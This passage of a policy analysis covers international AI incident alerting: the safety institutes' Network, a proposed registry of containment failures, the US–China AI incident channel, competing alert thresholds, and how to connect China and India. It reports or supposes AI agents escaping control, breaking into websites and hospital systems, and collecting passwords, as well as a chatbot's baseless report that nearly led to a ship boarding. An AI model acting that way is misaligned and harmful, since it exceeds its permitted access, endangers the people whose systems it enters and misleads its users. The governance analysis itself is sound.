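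The signatories think the safest course for now is to keep models that can carry out cyberattacks off the internet. They attribute the break-ins of 2026 only partly to the models' abilities, and *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes them describing some of the break-ins as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices".

A registry of such failures would need a firmer mandate than the Network has, because companies would have to report things they would rather hide. The signatories consider voluntary commitments insufficient. The registry would not replace contact points, because it would cover failed containment but not, for example, a criminal using a fully controlled model to attack a hospital. The scientists also do not seem to have asked for staff to be available at night.

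The registry could, however, work well alongside the Network. Contact points could send the registry a report after each emergency, once the affected organisations had repaired their systems. They should not forward alerts automatically, because a government that expected publication would write less candidly. The registry could also draw on the guidance for testing agents that the Network's members are planning. Governments would still have to agree to create it, but Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with the risks from rogue AI systems.

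Canada's proposed "technology stability board" would serve a different purpose, evaluating models before their release. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said in September that he had discussed it with his G7 counterparts, according to the Canadian Press report in Narcity. Prime Minister Mark Carney had suggested modelling such a body on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations. No government had launched or formally announced the technology stability board at that point.

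The Financial Stability Board has no treaty either. The G20 set it up in 2009, and its charter creates no legal rights or obligations, yet it has a permanent secretariat in Basel. An AI board on the same model would not give alerts a firmer legal basis, but it could provide the staff and money that the Network lacks. The board Solomon described would overlap with the institutes' testing and leave alerts to another body. It would probably have to borrow the institutes' experts or compete for them.

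France's plan for a high-level G7 group, which is only an option, comes closer to emergency work. The group would coordinate the G7's separate channels for digital policy, cybersecurity, finance and diplomacy, including when a serious AI development moves fast. Its members would still need someone to tell them what had happened, and the contact points could do that. 春夏冬 reports that France's summary of the October meeting lists the Network among the existing bodies whose work the G7 could draw on, along with standards organisations and an OECD working group.

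A G7 group could not take over the alerts, because it would leave out four of the Network's members. Two of them, Kenya and South Korea, joined the October meeting only for the discussion about protecting young people online. If the Network ran the contact points, most G7 countries would receive alerts directly, but Germany and Italy, which have no seats of their own, would depend on the EU's contact point to forward them.

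## China's absence and the American–Chinese incident channel

Germany and Italy could receive alerts through the European Union, but China has no such arrangement with the Network. If a Chinese company lost control of an agent that then entered hospital computers in Japan and Kenya, the contact points there could share information, but they would have no agreed number in Beijing for someone able to reach the company. China would also miss the Network's alerts, which would be nearly as bad. An Australian alert about an American agent collecting passwords from government websites would reach nine partners but no Chinese ministry, although Chinese ministries might run the same software. The agent could also attack members through a Chinese server whose operators had not been warned.

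Chinese models are also used far from China. According to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), Chinese models were processing about 61 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a week on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, roughly three times the American total. The article is a reposted blog and OpenRouter carries only part of the world's AI traffic, so the ratio is weak evidence of overall use. Anyone can download several of the best Chinese models, and a developer cannot switch off a copy running on someone else's computer in Nairobi, but it could tell Kenya which safeguards the model had and how people usually get around them. The British and American institutes can work some of this out by testing, as they did with Kimi K3, but asking the developer would be faster.

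### China's counterpart to the institutes

China's nearest equivalent to an institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit. It is a coalition of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry. The Association has presented itself abroad as the Chinese counterpart of the AI safety institutes. Some of its members are close to the government, but a coalition of universities and laboratories presumably cannot order a company to stop a model or make promises for the Chinese state. It could supply experts on call, but the duty officer should be based elsewhere, as in most of the Network's countries.

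It is not clear whether the Network's founders invited China or, if they did, whether China refused. China had signed the declaration of the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, alongside Britain and the United States. It did not sign the Seoul statement from which the Network grew, but that does not show that it refused an invitation. Nor is it clear whether the Association and the Network have ever met formally. The UK institute, as coordinator, should know. A planner should ask it before drafting any offer to Beijing, because the wording should depend on whether China refused an invitation in 2024 or never received one.

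China's national emergency plan, revised in early 2025, lists AI security among the risks the authorities must prepare for. That April, Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's leadership that China needed systems for monitoring AI, warning of risks early and responding to emergencies. Since November 2025, Chinese rules have required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious network incidents within an hour, compared with 72 hours under the pending American rule. The authorities would therefore probably hear quickly about an attack on a Chinese power company. They might not hear quickly about an agent that left a Chinese laboratory and did all its damage abroad, because the operator reporting the harm would be foreign.

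China has not publicly named the office that would answer a foreign alert about AI. The most likely candidate, judging by its current work, is CNCERT, the national technical team for cyber emergencies, which works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. CNCERT and its counterparts in Australia, Japan, Singapore and South Korea belong to APCERT, a regional group of such teams that holds a joint drill every year. Officials in these four Network countries may therefore already have a Chinese number to call about a hacked server, though no one has agreed to use it for AI.

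### From a proposal in Manhattan to a summit in Shenzhen

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system directly to Chinese officials in Manhattan, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. The two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion.

The Huxiu blogger suspects that a military mistake led to the alert system. According to Huxiu's retelling of a CNN report published two days earlier, an American intelligence analyst used a chatbot that spring to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The only evidence for the blogger's suspicion is the order of the dates, and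 a proposal to another government usually takes more than two days to prepare. Neither government has linked the mistake to the alert system.

The American and Chinese governments announced their agreement a day apart, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. On 25 September, the White House said the countries had "established" a Super Intelligence Dialogue and agreed on "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese text, from 26 September, refers to a China-U.S. AI Dialogue and a channel "for AI incidents". The White House expected the next exchange "by November" and Beijing "in November".

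The White House also claimed that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "SI", according to the AFP report in Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Chinese state media kept using "AI", for example in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The two terms mean the same thing under Trump's executive order, so the difference probably does not affect the channel's scope. A bigger problem is that neither text defines an incident.

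The two sides seem to count the meetings differently. On 28 September, China's commerce ministry said they had already held the first session of the dialogue during that month's trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The American administration said the first talks would take place in November, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

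The ministry's statement also places the dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, which Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead. Both men can reach their leaders, which would help in a severe emergency. But they also negotiate tariffs, and an alert line that depends on them could suffer when trade talks go badly. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met again, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected.

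Bessent gave the fullest American account of the channel at a gala in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. He also expected the countries to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. The channel would let either government quickly warn the other about a serious incident involving its models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). He gave no start date and did not explain how officials would handle an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

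Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, which Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) takes from Xinhua, Xi asked for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI. The main AI result that Bessent reported afterwards, speaking to CNBC, was the presidents' agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement is weaker than the September texts because no written statement released after the talks contains it, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes. The published accounts of the summit include no new rules for the incident channel.

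The dialogue was due to continue on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Anyone planning to connect the Network with the channel should first find out whether that session took place and whether the two sides named an office or agreed on an alert threshold.

### What would trigger an alert, and who would send it

Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, it was still unclear from the public statements who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Huxiu adds that the Chinese side had not clearly committed to the hotline, and that the governments had yet to settle who decides what counts as a serious threat. China does not want the United States to decide that alone.

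Experts who spoke to VOA suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Bessent's threshold depends on whose model is involved. The table applies the three thresholds to two real break-ins, the cargo ship, and an invented hospital case. The answers are inferences from brief remarks, and the experts might answer differently.

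| Event | Bessent: a serious incident involving the sender's models | Triolo: an agent enters systems in either country | Chan: serious physical or economic harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Yes, if the United States considers it serious | Yes | Probably not |
| An OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare portal | Doubtful, given the minor harm | No, because Australia is a third country | No |
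| A chatbot's false report nearly leads to the boarding of a Chinese ship | Possibly | No | No, because the operation stopped in time |
| An American agent accidentally shuts down a Chinese hospital | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three versions cover the hospital case, but governments would probably call each other about that even without an agreement. The versions differ on the cases where an officer would need one. Triolo's trigger is the easiest to apply at night because an officer can often see a break-in before knowing its effects. But taken literally, it would require Washington to tell Beijing about American agents breaking into an American company, which the White House would surely resist. Bessent's version is hard to apply because a victim often cannot tell whose model is attacking it. China should be able to ask whether an unknown agent in a Chinese hospital is American, even if China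 has no model of its own to report on.

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks with AI. She told VOA that the leaders of both countries should hear quickly about anything that affects nuclear command systems. The two militaries have their own lines for dangerous misunderstandings. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that their working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also promised at the September summit to speed up this work. A mistake like the one about the cargo ship should be handled on those military lines. The governments should say so in advance, because an officer who calls the Treasury about a ship will lose time when there may be little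 to spare.

Triolo's advice on staffing comes closest to giving the institutes a role. He thought the channel would need dedicated technical staff, who could work through existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. That would suit an arrangement in which a cyber or crisis centre answers the telephone and calls an expert. The American experts could come from the US institute and the Chinese experts from the laboratories in the Association. The exchange about testing that Bessent expects would let the two groups get to know each other before an emergency.

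This is harder because the US institute also examines rival countries' AI systems. A Chinese expert who described how a Chinese model had failed would be helping the office that looks for faults in such models, and an American expert would have a similar worry about Beijing. Both could share only what the agent is doing to other people's systems. China's proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, which EconoTimes mentions, might also make a Chinese expert hesitate to send technical details, although the ministries proposing them say that normal international exchanges could continue.

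Neither government can pass on incidents that its companies do not report. Triolo argued that both would first need domestic rules requiring the major developers to report serious incidents, before agreeing on a shared threshold. The American rules are still unsettled. Abiri (2026), in the Caixin opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, wants the dialogue to turn next to what developers must do before they release a system. Better testing would prevent some emergencies, but the duty to report should come first, because the channel cannot work without reports and could start without an agreement on testing.

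### Four ways to reach Beijing

The most complete solution would be for China to join the Network. Its experts would take part in the joint tests, use the same definitions and know the people who might call them. These are most of what makes the institutes useful in an emergency. A Chinese institute that had helped read the agents' logs in 2025 would understand a foreign request for logs much faster than an office without that experience.

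The obvious objection to admitting China is espionage. Members discuss how to elicit dangerous behaviour from models, and their alerts may describe unrepaired weaknesses. If China had been a member, an alert to all members about the China-linked espionage with Claude Code might have gone to the government behind it. Supporters could answer that the Network already leaves secrets to other channels and that duty officers could choose recipients case by case. This is a fair reply about alerts, but it does not help much with the testing work. The members would also have to agree to admit China, and the American institute might refuse, given its stated aims in the Network. China might not want to join either, since its foreign ministry advocates a central role for the United Nations.

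China could instead become an observer for alerts only. It would name a duty officer, take part in drills and receive the alerts that members chose to send it, but it would not attend the meetings on testing. This would give Nairobi a direct line to Beijing with few drawbacks, though members might be less candid with one another. An Australian officer who knew that every message might reach Beijing would write less, so Canada and Japan would learn less.

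Two address lists would deal with most of this. The officer would write to members by default and would have to take a separate step to include the observer. The sample alert about the Medicare breach left out the name of the vulnerable website, so Australia could have sent China nearly the same text. A harder problem is that China might not accept second-class status. Its foreign ministry says that the dialogue with Washington rests on respect, fairness and reciprocity. If members chose what to send China, China would probably ask to choose what it sent them, and they would have to accept that.

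A single member could also relay messages to Beijing for the others, which would then not have to admit a new member or sign anything with China. Australia is one candidate. In November, its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, and Chinese Premier Li Qiang agreed to set up a dialogue on AI safety, governance and applications, according to UDN's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制*. That dialogue does not include an alert line, and adding one would need a further agreement.

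Relaying takes time, however. In 2024, an office in the Budapest network had a 56% chance of replying within an hour. If the Australian and Chinese offices each answered at that rate, independently of each other, the chance that both would reply within an hour of being called would be 31%. Calling Singapore at the same time as a second relay would raise it to about 45%, so many alerts would still arrive late.

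A relay can also change a warning's meaning. Chinese uses the same word, *anquan*, for safety and security, so Beijing could mistake a warning about an accident for one about an attack. The officer relaying it might also shorten "suspected, confidence low" to "suspected", or soften a sentence to avoid offence. The best protection is for the relay to forward the original form word for word, with a translation and the sender's phone number. China could then call the sender directly and would need the relay only for the first contact.

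The remaining option is to keep the channels separate and have American and Chinese duty officers use the Network's message format on their own line. An American officer who received an alert from Kenya could then pass it to Beijing without rewriting it, and a Chinese reply would list known facts and suspicions separately, in the same order. The format contains no secrets, so the members could publish it without admitting China to the Network.

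The drawback is that the other nine members would depend on Washington to pass their warnings on, and on Washington and Beijing to keep talking. American–Chinese military talks on safety at sea rest on an agreement signed in 1998, but the meetings stopped in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. A 20-month gap like that would make an AI alert line useless for most of that time. Triolo thought an AI incident channel could stay useful during periods of tension if both sides protect sensitive information. But the suspension of the military talks had nothing to do with a leak, which suggests that protecting information would not be enough.

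The members should start with separate lines to Beijing and a shared form for messages, and keep one member ready to relay. Australia, Singapore or the European Union could agree on its own number with Beijing, so that a quarrel between two governments would not cut off the others. The UN's directory of cyber contacts already exists and is open to China, so it could serve as a fallback, though a poor one. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the September summit may already have achieved nearly as much as the American–Chinese relationship allows, but a common form would require very little more. If the lines still worked after a year of test calls, observer status for China would be worth proposing. Membership could wait until the governments trusted each other enough to share more than warnings.

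### India and other countries outside the Network

The Network also lacks contacts in countries much friendlier to its members than China. Indian companies run computer systems for clients all over the world, so an AI agent that stole an Indian contractor's passwords could reach a British bank or a Kenyan ministry through the contractor's usual connection. India announced its own AI safety institute in January 2025 and hosted the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, but it is not among the Network's ten members. The United Arab Emirates, where American companies are building large data centres, is not a member either.

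India would be fairly easy to connect. Its computer emergency team, CERT-In, has required organisations to report many kinds of cyber incidents within six hours since 2022, so it already has a desk that receives such reports. Espionage is less of an objection for India than for China, although India would also want to know why it should answer calls from a network in which it has no vote. The members could offer India observer status for alerts first, and work out the address lists and drills with a government that few of them distrust. If they later made China the same offer, Beijing would have less reason to see it as an insult aimed only at China.
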